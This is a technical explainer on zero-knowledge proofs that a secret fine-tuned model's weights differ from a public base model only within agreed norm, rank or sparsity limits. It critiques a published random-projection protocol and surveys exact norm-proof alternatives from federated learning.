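# Zero-knowledge proofs that a fine-tuned model stays within an agreed distance of its base model

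## What does a drift proof claim, and what is it built from?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model, called the base model. It changes some or all of the model's weights, the long list of numbers that make it up. A drift proof is a cryptographic proof about how far the weights moved, or in what pattern. It allows a company to convince an outsider that its secret fine-tuned weights differ from the base model's only within an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about them. Shang and Chen proposed the idea in April 2026. They call the goal fine-tuning integrity and the proofs succinct model difference proofs. A later revision, with Yu as a third author, changed the theorems, the prototype and the measurements.

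Suppose a firm downloads an open language model, fine-tunes it on its own support records, and sells access to the result. It tells one customer, a bank, that it made only a rank-8 update. Many firms could truthfully make this claim because a popular fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix, learns two thin matrices, and adds their product to the frozen one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while the two thin matrices of a rank-8 update have 65,536 in total. The bank could check the claim by subtracting the base model's weights from the firm's and computing the rank of the difference, but the firm won't share its weights because they are what it sells, so the bank has to take the firm's word.

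### Three limits on the change

Write $W_0$ for one weight matrix of the base model and $W^*$ for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The drift is the difference between them, $\Delta = W^* - W_0$. A model has hundreds of such matrices and vectors, and a drift proof deals with one of them, a block, at a time. The set of differences that the two sides agree to allow for a block is its drift class. Shang and Chen treat three:

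$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{norm}}(\varepsilon) = \{\Delta : \|\Delta\|_F \le \varepsilon\}, \quad \text{where } \|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}^2}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{rank}}(r) = \{\Delta : \text{rank}(\Delta) \le r\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sparse}}(k) = \{\Delta : \text{at most } k \text{ entries of } \Delta \text{ are nonzero}\}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\Delta\|_F$ in the first line is ordinary distance, with the matrix read as one long vector. The rank is the number of rows that are independent of one another, so a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank 1. Three small drifts show how differently these limits behave:

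$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Drift | Frobenius norm | Rank | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | about 13 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Drift A meets a tight norm limit even though it changes every weight and has rank 2, the maximum for a two-by-two matrix. Both rows of B are multiples of (1, 2), so B meets a rank limit of 1, and it would still do so if every entry were a million times larger. C meets a sparsity limit of 1 because it changes only one weight, but that change is enormous. Rank and sparsity limits therefore don't bound the size of a change, and a norm limit doesn't restrict its rank or the number of weights it affects. The one fixed relation between the classes is that a drift meeting a sparsity limit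 of k also meets a rank limit of k, though the reverse is rarely true, because a matrix with k nonzero entries has rank at most k but a matrix of rank k usually has more than k nonzero entries.

A norm limit also doesn't show how the change is spread across the weights. In the matrix of 16.8 million weights, a Frobenius norm of 1 could mean that a typical weight moved by about 0.00024, or that one weight moved by 1 and the rest didn't change. A policy, the agreed list that assigns a drift class to each block, can close some of these gaps by setting two limits at once, such as rank at most 8 and norm at most ε.

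### Who holds what

The firm is the prover, so it holds the fine-tuned weights and makes the proof. The bank, or an auditor working for it, is the verifier. The verifier has the policy, the proof and some short values that stand in for the secret weights.

The bank should assume very little about the firm. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for cryptographic audits of secret models, and it carries over well to drift proofs. The model provider is malicious. It may submit any weights, however it obtained them, and ignore any instruction that the protocol does not enforce. The auditor is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. The only limit on the provider is that it lacks the computing power to break standard cryptography.

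A drift proof shows that the final weights are within the agreed distance of the base model's, regardless of how they were produced. A rank-8 update entered by hand can pass just as a trained one can, provided it stays within that distance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol that instead verifies the training process. The trainer proves that the released weights came from a public starting point through an agreed training program (data, sampling, loss, optimizer and settings), run on a dataset to which the trainer had committed.

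The statement also involves no test of the model, so drift proofs avoid one known weakness of audits. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the audit data in advance can forge training data around it, and so certify a model at over 99% accuracy when it scores below 30% on fresh samples. A drift proof has no audit data to exploit, but it gives no direct evidence about how the model behaves.

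In the bank's case the base model is public, which prevents an easy way to cheat. If the base were secret and the prover supplied the stand-in values for both sets of weights, it could submit its fine-tuned weights as both the base and the fine-tuned model. The drift would then be zero and would pass every policy. Someone other than the prover, such as the company that made the base, therefore has to vouch for a secret base. With a public base, the bank can process the downloaded weights itself once and reuse the result for every later proof about the same base. This processing takes more computation for larger models. Both sides must agree on the exact file, because a copy rounded to lower precision differs from the original in nearly every entry.

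A public base also reduces what must be kept secret. Since $W^* = W_0 + \Delta$, hiding the fine-tuned weights from somebody who has $W_0$ amounts to hiding the drift. If the fine-tuned weights were public too, there would be nothing to hide, and the bank could measure the drift itself by subtracting $W_0$ from $W^*$. Luck and colleagues note that audits of open models can do without the zero-knowledge property and without commitments to the weights.

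### The cryptographic tools

A commitment is a short value that stands in for the secret weights. The prover computes it from a message $m$ and a fresh random number $\rho$, as $\text{Commit}(m; \rho)$, and can later open it by revealing both. A commitment is hiding if it leaks nothing about the message, and binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. Without the random number, a bank that suspected the firm of serving the base model unchanged, or with some well-known public adapter, could check that guess by computing its commitment and comparing the two.

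Commitments and proofs of this kind work in a finite field, which here means whole-number arithmetic modulo a large prime $q$. Weights are fractions, so the prover first applies a fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each weight by a fixed scale, rounds the result, and writes negative numbers as $q$ minus their absolute value. With a scale of 100 and $q = 10{,}007$, the weight 0.3 becomes 30 and −0.4 becomes 9,967. Addition and multiplication still work on the encoded weights, apart from rounding error and the fact that a product carries the scale twice. However, nothing in the field marks 9,967 as a small negative number, so a proof that a value is small needs extra machinery to rule out large values.

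The next step is to turn a matrix into a polynomial, with the weights as coefficients:

$$P_W(X, Y) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} X^i Y^j$$

This helps because two different polynomials have different values at almost every point. Drift B above becomes $3 + 6Y + 5X + 10XY$. Change its last entry from 10 to 11 and the two polynomials differ by $XY$, which is zero only where $x = 0$ or $y = 0$, at $2q - 1$ of the $q^2$ possible points. A verifier who compares the two polynomials at one random point will therefore miss the altered entry with a probability slightly under $2/q$. In general, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials whose difference has total degree at most $D$ are equal at a random point with probability at most $D/q$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this single comparison replaces 16.8 million entry-by-entry comparisons. The degree is 8,190 and the fields in common use have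 about $2^{255}$ elements, so the chance of a miss is near $2^{-242}$.

For this random-point check, the verifier uses a polynomial commitment to get the value of a polynomial it is not allowed to see. The prover commits to the whole polynomial, the verifier picks a point, and the prover returns the value at that point with a short proof that the value is correct. The prover must commit before learning the point, because otherwise it could easily construct a false polynomial that agrees with the true one there.

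Some claims are about sums rather than equalities, such as a claim about the squared Frobenius norm, which is a sum of 16.8 million squares in the running example. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a sum of $2^v$ terms in $v$ rounds, or 24 rounds for 16.8 million squares. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, calls it the most important single tool in the design of interactive proofs. The terms must be the values of a known kind of polynomial $g$ at every combination of zeros and ones. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, made by summing $g$ over the other variables that are not yet fixed. The verifier checks it against the previous round and then fixes the variable at a random value. Thaler's example is $g = 2X_1^3 + X_1X_3 + X_2X_3$, whose eight terms add up to 12. An honest prover first sends $8X_1^3 + 2X_1 + 1$. The verifier puts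 in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms the total of 12. It then picks a random value for the first variable, say 2, and the polynomial's value there, 69, becomes the total for the second round. At the end the verifier needs the value of $g$ at a single random point, which a polynomial commitment can provide.

A zero-knowledge proof combines such pieces into a protocol with three guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds. Soundness means that a cheating prover fails except with a small probability, called the soundness error. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. For short proofs, it matters whether soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Thaler calls a protocol a "proof" only if it does, and an "argument" if convincing proofs of false claims may exist but would take an impractically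 large amount of computation to find. Drift proofs are arguments in this sense.

A buyer should also check that a proof labelled "ZK" is actually zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. Such a proof might convince the bank and still leak information about the firm's weights.

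So far the verifier has had to be present to supply random points. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this requirement. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent up to then, and since it cannot predict or steer the output, the result serves as a random choice. The hash must also cover the commitments and the policy, or the prover could adjust them after seeing the challenge. The resulting proof is a single file that the firm makes once and any number of customers can check. However, the transformation makes cheating easier in one respect. With a live verifier, the prover has one try, and the verifier sees any failure. Without one, the prover can privately vary its first message and compute new challenges until it finds one that lets a false proof pass. A soundness error of one in a billion may be acceptable in a live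 exchange but is far too large here, because a determined prover can make a billion tries.

### The claim in full

With these tools the firm's promise becomes exact. ZKProof (2022), a reference document from a community effort to standardize the field, separates the public part of a claim, the instance, from the secret evidence for it, the witness. A relation fixes which witnesses count for which instances. For the drift of one block, the instance is $(C_0, C^*, \mathcal{F})$: a commitment to the base weights, a commitment to the fine-tuned weights, and the drift class. The witness is $(W_0, \rho_0, W^*, \rho^*)$, the two sets of weights with their random numbers. The witness counts if

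$$C_0 = \text{Commit}(W_0; \rho_0), \quad C^* = \text{Commit}(W^*; \rho^*), \quad W^* - W_0 \in \mathcal{F}.$$

If the base model is public, $W_0$ is part of the instance and the witness is only $(W^*, \rho^*)$. The bank checks the proof against $C^*$ and $\mathcal{F}$ (for example, rank at most 8) without seeing the witness.

### Why the prover must know compliant weights

A proof that only showed that some weights behind $C^*$ satisfy the policy would establish almost nothing, because a commitment can be opened to many different matrices. Stored at 16 bits per weight, the matrix in the running example takes up about 268 million bits, while a commitment might have 256. There are therefore vastly more possible matrices than commitments, and each commitment value must have an immense number of matrices that would open it. Many of these will comply with the policy, since even the rank-8 updates,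 with their 65,536 free numbers, far outnumber the commitment values. Binding makes a second opening infeasible to find, but it does not prevent one from existing. Some commitment schemes are also perfectly hiding, which means that for every commitment and every message, some random number opens the commitment to that message. Every commitment in such a scheme can in principle be opened to the base model itself, which has zero drift.

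Suppose the firm cheats by making an update of rank 200, committing to the result, and claiming rank 8. The statement "some opening of $C^*$ has drift of rank at most 8" is still true. Plain soundness guarantees only that false statements are rejected, so it doesn't rule out this kind of cheating. Thaler discusses a simpler case, in which a prover wants to show that it knows a password behind a published hash value. If every hash value has some password behind it, a verifier that accepted everything would satisfy plain soundness. ZKProof gives a similar example with discrete logarithms. In the group it uses, every element is some power of the generator, so an exponent always exists, but knowing it is hard.

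The bank needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that whoever makes an acceptable proof must know a witness. Cryptographers define "know" precisely using an extractor, an efficient algorithm that can run the prover repeatedly and, with non-negligible probability, output weights and random numbers that satisfy the relation above. A drift proof has knowledge soundness if there is such an extractor for every efficient prover that convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability. Because the extractor is efficient, the prover could run the same procedure on itself and find whatever the extractor finds.

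The extractor's ability to recover the secret weights doesn't contradict zero knowledge, because the extractor can rewind the prover and the bank can't. The extractor runs the prover up to a challenge, records the answer, then rewinds it and tries a different challenge, whereas the bank gets only one run.

Knowledge soundness establishes only that the firm knows some compliant weights that open the commitment $C^*$. The firm might still hope to prove its claim with those weights and use different ones later under the same commitment. It would then hold two openings of one commitment, which binding makes infeasible. Together, the two properties ensure that the only weights the firm can ever show to be behind $C^*$ are weights that satisfy the policy, as the bank wanted.

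The same issue arises with polynomial commitments. A binding scheme guarantees that some polynomial is consistent with all the prover's answers, and an extractable scheme also guarantees that the prover knows that polynomial. Thaler treats extractability as the counterpart of knowledge soundness and gives an example of a scheme that is binding but not extractable. A drift proof built on polynomial commitments needs extractable ones because the polynomial's coefficients are the weights the proof is about.

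The soundness theorems in Shang and Chen's April version assume that the commitments are binding and the smaller proofs inside the protocol are sound. They conclude that the drift stays within its limit, with some slack for the norm. The rank theorem refers to "the true drift", as if a commitment contained exactly one, but for a short commitment this phrase has no clear meaning until somebody produces an opening. If we charitably read "sound" as "knowledge-sound" throughout, the drift is the difference between the weights that the extractor outputs. The paper's discussion says that its constructions can be adapted to any extractable polynomial commitment scheme, so a fix is readily available, but the rank theorem itself assumes only binding and sound openings.

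The April version also has a second definition of soundness, which it uses for its result on the limits of short proofs. In that setting the verifier sees both $W_0$ and $W^*$, so only one drift is possible and plain soundness is enough. That definition cannot be used for the firm and the bank, where a commitment hides the weights. When the weights are secret, a soundness definition is adequate only if it requires an extractor that outputs the compliant weights. This applies to both the April version and the revision with Yu.

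## How can a proof show that the total change is small?

Suppose the firm fine-tuned every weight of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of adding a rank-8 update. The drift now has high rank and hardly any zeros, and the firm claims only that the drift's Frobenius norm is at most ε. Checking this directly means squaring and adding up 16.8 million secret numbers. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) replaces that sum with a few dozen random measurements of the drift. The idea is workable, but neither version of the paper gives a valid proof of the test's security, and the test as published accepts some drifts more than four times the limit.

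### The random-projection proof

Read the drift as one long list of numbers, give each number a random sign, and add them up. The result is a random projection, $z = \langle r, \Delta \rangle$, where $r$ is a vector of random +1s and −1s. Drift A from the last section has the entries 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 and a norm of 0.2. Of the 16 possible sign choices, six give a projection of 0, eight give ±0.2 and two give ±0.4. The average of $z^2$ is 0.04, which is exactly the squared norm. This holds for every drift, because the cross terms cancel on average. A projection much larger than the norm is rare, as Hoeffding's inequality shows:

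$$\Pr\big[|z| > t\big] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\|\Delta\|_F^2}\right)$$

The protocol in the April version runs as follows:

1. The prover commits to $W_0$ and $W^*$.
2. Both sides derive $m$ random sign vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$ from public randomness.
3. The prover computes each projection $z_i = \langle r_i, W^* - W_0 \rangle$ and commits to it.
4. For each $i$, the prover shows in zero knowledge that the committed $z_i$ is the correct inner product.
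5. For each $i$, the prover adds a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a given interval. Here the interval is $|z_i| \le \tau$.

The verifier accepts if all $2m$ proofs pass, and it never sees the projections themselves. The threshold is

$$\tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$$

where δ is a small failure probability that the two sides choose. With this threshold, Hoeffding's inequality gives a drift of norm ε at most a δ/m chance of exceeding τ in any one projection, so all $m$ projections stay within it with probability at least 1 − δ. The revision with Yu tests the protocol with $m = 40$ and δ = 0.005, which gives

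$$\tau/\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\ln(80/0.005)} = \sqrt{2\ln 16{,}000} = \sqrt{19.36} \approx 4.40$$

An honest firm therefore passes at least 99.5% of the time. (The April version's own definition of completeness requires 100%, which no test of this kind can reach, but an honest firm that fails can simply try again.)

The April version also confuses two norms. Its introduction sets the limit in the Frobenius norm, but its formal definition uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. It then claims that Hoeffding's bound carries over because the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm. This doesn't follow, because putting a smaller norm in the formula makes the bound stronger. For example, a drift that adds ε to every diagonal entry of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of ε, so it complies, but its Frobenius norm is 64ε and its projections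 are typically around 64ε too. An honest prover with this drift would almost never pass. Random projections measure the Frobenius norm, so a policy that uses them has to set its limit in that norm.

### Does the test reject drifts that are too large?

So far the argument covers only honest provers. For cheating provers, the soundness theorem in the April version bounds the norm of an accepted drift by (1 + γ)ε, except with probability δ, where γ is "some absolute constant". The revised theorem is more specific and puts the point of rejection at about 1.35ε in the setting above.

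Neither follows from the proof given. To show that the test catches a large drift, the proof must show that the test's projections often exceed τ. Hoeffding's inequality can't show this, because it gives only an upper bound on how often projections exceed a given size. The April proof sketch cites it for the claim that each projection exceeds τ with at least some constant probability. The revision's longer proof makes the same mistake in its first step, and its second step fails whenever ε is above about 2.

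The theorem is also false, and the simplest counterexample is a drift in a single weight. If one weight moves by $s$ and the others don't change, every projection equals $s$ or $-s$, whatever the random signs are. The drift therefore always passes when $s$ is at most 4.40ε. No absolute constant γ would make the April theorem true, because τ/ε grows without limit as δ shrinks. At $m = 40$ and δ = $2^{-30}$, a drift of 7.1ε in a single weight always passes.

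Most real fine-tuning spreads the drift over many weights. Each projection is then close to normally distributed with standard deviation $\|\Delta\|_F$. For a drift of 1.5ε the threshold lies 4.40/1.5 ≈ 2.93 standard deviations out, and a normal variable goes beyond that with probability 0.0034. The chance that all 40 projections stay inside is

$$(1 - 0.0034)^{40} \approx 0.87$$

The same calculation for other sizes gives these chances of acceptance:

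| Norm of the drift | Spread over many weights | All in one weight |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 99.96% | 100% |
| 1.35ε | 96% | 100% |
| 1.5ε | 87% | 100% |
| 2ε | 32% | 100% |
| 3ε | 0.2% | 100% |
| 4ε | 0.0003% | 100% |
| 4.5ε | under 0.0001% | 0% |

Yet the revision with Yu reports that its prototype rejected 498 of 500 drifts of norm 1.5ε, when the expected number from the table is about 63. An unusual arrangement of the drift cannot explain the difference, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every arrangement. At 1.5ε, it gives each projection at most a 2.7% chance of exceeding τ. Any drift of that size must therefore pass at least $(1 - 0.027)^{40}$, or about one third, of the time, so the expected number of rejections is at most 334.

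A lower threshold of about 2.3ε could produce the reported rate. The test would then reject 99.6% of spread-out drifts of norm 1.5ε, but it would also reject about 60% of honest drifts of norm ε. So either the prototype used a different threshold from the published one, or the drifts it tested were larger than 1.5ε in the Frobenius norm, or the test differed from its description in some other way. The reported rate should therefore not count as evidence for the published protocol.

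The April version makes an even stronger claim, that the test rejects any drift more than 10% over the limit with confidence at least 1 − δ, for δ below $2^{-30}$. Its experiments used ε = 0.05, for which its formula gives about 8,300 projections if the formula's unstated constant is 1. But by Hoeffding's inequality, the test would then reject a drift of 1.1ε with a probability of less than one in five million.

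A useful measure for such tests is the slack factor: how many times over the norm limit a drift can be and still have a real chance of acceptance. For the published test with 40 projections, the single-weight drift shows that it is at least 4.4. A correct upper bound needs an inequality that works in the other direction, and the Paley–Zygmund inequality does. The average of $z^4$ is never more than $3\|\Delta\|_F^4$, and from this it follows that, for any θ between 0 and 1,

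$$\Pr\big[z^2 > \theta\,\|\Delta\|_F^2\big] \ge \frac{(1-\theta)^2}{3}$$

For a drift of 7.1ε, this gives each projection at least a 12.6% chance of exceeding τ, so the probability that all 40 stay within τ is at most 0.0045. A theorem with 7.1 in place of 1.35 would hold in this setting if the arithmetic does not wrap around and the prover gets only one try.

### A number of projections that depends on the units

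The April version sets $m$ in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\delta)$. But ε is a distance between weights, so its value depends on the unit used for the weights. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.005 and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 2,100 projections. If the same weights are written in thousandths, ε becomes 50 and the formula gives one projection, even though the model and the policy are unchanged.

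The likely cause is a mix-up between two quantities with the same letter. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to a similar test. Under this lemma, $k$ random projections estimate a vector's length to within a relative error of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/k}$. The number of projections therefore grows with one over the square of the relative error, which has no units. For a drift proof, the number needed depends on how far a drift must exceed the limit before the verifier insists on catching it, not on the limit itself.

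The problem is also practical. The revision's test on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, used ε = 3. At δ = 0.005, the paper's formula then gives $m = 3$, although the prototype used 40. With three projections, a cheat could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount. The two changes cancel in a projection whenever the two weights get the same sign, which happens half the time, so a drift of any size would pass all three projections one time in eight.

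### How a prover could cheat

When the projection vectors are chosen matters as much as the threshold. The April version lists them among the public parameters, which exist before the prover commits to anything. It also caches the base model's projections to speed up the prototype, which helps mainly if several proofs use the same vectors. A prover who knows the vectors in advance can look for two weights whose signs agree in all 40 of them. A given pair does so with probability $2^{-40}$, but a matrix of $2^{24}$ weights has about $2^{47}$ pairs, so about 128 of them should agree. Raising one weight of such a pair and lowering the other by the same amount produces a change whose projections are all exactly zero, however large the change is. The vectors must therefore come from randomness that the prover cannot know until it has committed to $W^*$, and each new proof needs new vectors.

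A prover can also cheat by exploiting the finite field, where large numbers wrap around modulo the prime $q$. Suppose two entries of the drift both equal $(q+1)/2$ and the rest are zero. If a projection gives the two entries opposite signs, they cancel. If it gives them the same sign, they add up to $q + 1$ or its negative, which is 1 or −1 modulo $q$. Every projection is therefore tiny, although the drift is about as large as the field allows. With the toy values from the last section, $q = 10{,}007$ and a scale of 100, each entry is 5,004, which decodes to −50.03. Two weights that each move by −50.03 make a drift of norm 71, but no projection is larger than 0.01.

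The April protocol does not prevent this, because its range proofs cover the projections and not the entries of the drift. In a field of realistic size, such weights would be far larger than any in a working model, but the verifier cannot see this because it has only a commitment. If the software that later decodes the weights clips oversized values to the largest number its format can hold, the served model will have two enormous weights that the proof did not detect.

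Finally, the prototype uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation, so a prover can retry in private. Committing to the same weights with a fresh random number gives 40 new vectors, and the prover needs to build the proofs only when all 40 projections happen to be small. With an error of δ = 0.005, this takes about 200 tries. By the table above, a firm whose drift is spread out needs about three tries if the drift is twice the limit, and fewer than 500 if it is three times the limit.

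A firm that keeps retrying can pass the test with a change of any size. If one weight goes up by some huge amount and another goes down by the same amount, all 40 projections are zero with probability $2^{-40}$. Getting that result takes about a trillion tries, but each try requires only a new random number in the commitment, some hashing and checking two signs per vector, so a modest cluster could do it. The 40-projection test may be good enough for a live auditor who picks the vectors and counts the failures, but it is not secure as a certificate that the firm makes on its own and gives to customers.

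### Adding up the squared projections

Most of the slack comes from checking each projection separately. The threshold has to be high enough that none of 40 honest projections exceeds it, so a drift whose projections all fall just below the threshold passes. A better statistic is the sum of the squares, $S = z_1^2 + \dots + z_m^2$, which on average equals $m\|\Delta\|_F^2$. Concentrating the drift in one weight does not help it pass this check, since the squares of 40 projections of size $s$ add up to $40s^2$.

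Talwar used this statistic in 2022 for federated learning, where many devices jointly train a model and each sends an update. In Talwar's protocol, a device splits its update into shares for several servers, at least one of which has to be honest. The servers project their shares, add noise for privacy, and compute the length of the combined projection. The device does no extra work. Talwar defines completeness for vectors of norm up to 1 and soundness only for those above some larger norm ρ, and notes that reducing this gap would be useful. The noise contributes to the gap. A drift proof doesn't need the noise, because commitments hide the projections.

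If the random vectors have normally distributed entries instead of signs, $S/\|\Delta\|_F^2$ follows the chi-square distribution exactly, whatever the arrangement of the drift. Talwar quotes tail bounds for it in both directions, including the lower-tail bound that the drift-proof papers needed. For 40 projections the standard tables are sharper. A chi-square variable with 40 degrees of freedom is above 66.8 with probability 0.005 and below 20.7 with the same probability. If the verifier accepts $S$ up to $66.8\varepsilon^2$, then an honest drift passes 99.5% of the time, and a drift passes at most 0.5% of the time once its norm reaches

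$$\varepsilon\sqrt{66.8/20.7} \approx 1.8\varepsilon$$

With the same number of projections, the slack factor is therefore 1.8 instead of at least 4.4, and a drift of 1.5ε passes about 12% of the time instead of 87%. RiseFL, another federated learning system, also bounds a sum of squared projections, and does so inside a zero-knowledge proof.

Summing the squares does not prevent wraparound or retries. The best examples to follow for those problems are two designs from lattice cryptography, where proofs that a secret vector is short are common. One is a 2022 secret-sharing scheme by Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, and the other is the proof system LaBRADOR. Both use 256 projections with random vectors in which each entry is 0 with probability 1/2, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each.

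The trick with $(q+1)/2$ fails when zeros are allowed, because in half of the projections exactly one of the two entries gets a zero and the other remains at its full size. The test also works for other large entries. Suppose the drift has an entry $w$ whose size modulo $q$ is more than twice the threshold, and let $c$ be the sum of everything else in the projection. If $c$ is above the threshold, the projection is too large whenever $w$ gets a zero. If $c$ is within the threshold, then $c + w$ and $c - w$ are both too large, so the projection is too large whenever $w$ gets a sign. Either way, each projection is too large with probability at least 1/2. (With signs only, the argument fails because $c + w$ and $c - w$ can both be small when $w$ is near $q/2$.) After 256 projections, the chance of missing an oversized entry is at most $2^{-256}$. Once every entry is small, 16.8 million of them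 cannot add up to anything near $q$, so the ordinary analysis without wraparound applies.

The slack then follows from the chi-square distribution. With half of the entries zero, the sum of 256 squared projections averages $128\|\Delta\|_F^2$. For a chi-square variable $Q$ with $k$ degrees of freedom, a standard bound is

$$\Pr[Q \le ak] \le \left(a\,e^{1-a}\right)^{k/2} \quad \text{for } a < 1$$

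with the same expression bounding $\Pr[Q \ge ak]$ for $a > 1$. At $k = 256$ the right-hand side equals $2^{-128}$ when $a\,e^{1-a} = 1/2$, which has the solutions $a \approx 0.232$ and $a \approx 2.68$. Multiplied by 128, these give about 30 and 343. Treating the projections as normally distributed, the sum therefore lies between $30\|\Delta\|_F^2$ and $343\|\Delta\|_F^2$, except with probability around $2^{-128}$ on each side.

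A verifier who accepts sums up to $343\varepsilon^2$ almost never rejects an honest prover, and the slack factor is $\sqrt{343/30}$, or about 3.4. If an honest failure rate of 0.5% is acceptable, the threshold can drop to about $159\varepsilon^2$ and the slack factor to 2.3. With a soundness error of $2^{-128}$, a dishonest prover can't realistically succeed by retrying, as it could with an error of 0.005. This is the version of the random-projection proof that could support a certificate, provided the policy states that "at most ε" means "at most about 2.3ε".

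### Exact norm proofs

Some policies may not allow slack. Exact proofs have a longer record in federated learning, where the problem is nearly the same. A device's update is the difference between its own weights and those of the shared model, which everybody knows. The server needs to limit the update's norm so that one malicious device cannot overpower the rest, while the device needs to keep the update secret.

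*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) has each device commit separately to every entry of its update and to the square of every entry. The device proves that each second commitment holds the square of the value in the first. The commitments are additively homomorphic, which means that anyone can combine them into a commitment to the sum of their values. The server combines the commitments to the squares to get a commitment to the squared norm, without learning the norm itself. One range proof then shows that the squared norm is under the limit.

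That would be enough over the ordinary integers, but modulo $q$ a device could choose an entry so large that the sum of squares wraps around to a small number. RoFL therefore adds a range proof for every entry. These proofs don't restrict honest devices, whose entries can't exceed the norm limit anyway, but they account for most of the computation. For 262,000 weights, making the proof took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds per device to check it, and each device sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as the plain update.

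RoFL has a shortcut for policies that limit each entry separately instead of the total. The server waits for the commitments, then picks a random sample of entries and asks for range proofs only on those, which cuts the proving time from 154 seconds to 9. The shortcut relies on the assumption that a harmful update must break the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. Lycklama and colleagues point out that it is unsafe for the total norm, because one oversized entry can make the sum wrap around, and a sample will almost certainly miss that entry.

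Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, avoid the separate range proofs with a fact from number theory. Every non-negative integer is the sum of four squares. To show that a secret integer vector $x$ has norm at most $B$, the prover finds integers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ with

$$\|x\|^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = B^2$$

If the drift is (3, −5, 2) and the limit is $B = 10$, the squares of the drift's entries add up to 38, which is 62 less than $B^2 = 100$. Since 62 = 49 + 9 + 4 + 0, the four helpers are 7, 3, 2 and 0. If the drift were over the limit, the difference would be negative, and no four squares could add up to it.

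Modulo a prime, though, the squares can add up to the right total even when the drift is too large. With $q = 10{,}007$, a prover whose drift is a single entry of 100 can choose the helpers 9, 5, 1 and 0. The squares add up to 10,000 + 81 + 25 + 1 = 10,107, which is 100 modulo $q$, so a drift of 100 passes as one of 10. To rule this out, the prover must also show that the entries and helpers are all small enough that the sum of their squares doesn't wrap around. For a vector of $\ell$ entries, Ma and colleagues require each of these numbers to be below $\sqrt{q/(2\ell+8)}$. In this example the limit is 31.6, which excludes the entry of 100.

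This second condition can be very loose. For the matrix of 16.8 million weights and Armadillo's 253-bit prime, the bound on each entry is about $2^{114}$, while honest entries in a typical fixed-point encoding have perhaps 30 or 40 bits. An approximate proof with a very large slack factor is therefore enough, and Armadillo uses one. The final limit on the norm is still exact, because the equation measures the norm and the approximate proof only excludes wraparound.

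The equation is an inner product of the vector with itself, and Armadillo proves it with Bulletproofs, a proof system well suited to inner products. Bulletproofs works on two committed vectors, so the prover in a drift proof built this way must also show that both are the same. A plain inner-product proof of this kind is short but not zero-knowledge, so the prover adds random masks to the vectors before running it.

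On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, the exact proof took 0.14 seconds for about 1,000 entries and 2.06 seconds for about 16,000. Proving a limit on each entry took longer, 5.83 seconds at the larger size, because every entry needs its own helper squares. A device's commitments and proofs total 41–43 KB at every size tested. This is far less than in RoFL, mainly because Armadillo commits to whole vectors instead of single entries. ACORN, an earlier system whose more robust variant is Armadillo's main point of comparison, uses the same norm proofs but deals with malicious devices differently. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are out of scope for their system. If the time for the exact proof kept growing in proportion to the number of entries, a single matrix of 16.8 million weights would take about 35 minutes on that one thread.

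### An exact proof by sum-check

For blocks of this size, the sum-check protocol from the last section is a natural alternative. The prover treats the drift as a polynomial $\tilde\Delta$ in 24 variables, with degree at most 1 in each. When the variables are set to the binary digits of an entry's position, $\tilde\Delta$ equals that entry. The squared norm is then the sum of $\tilde\Delta^2$ over all $2^{24}$ combinations of zeros and ones, which is the kind of sum the protocol can check.

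Drift B, with entries 3, 6, 5 and 10, is small enough to follow by hand. Its polynomial is $\tilde\Delta = 3 + 2X_1 + 3X_2 + 2X_1X_2$, and its squared norm is 9 + 36 + 25 + 100 = 170. In the first round the prover sends

$$\tilde\Delta(X_1, 0)^2 + \tilde\Delta(X_1, 1)^2 = 20X_1^2 + 60X_1 + 45$$

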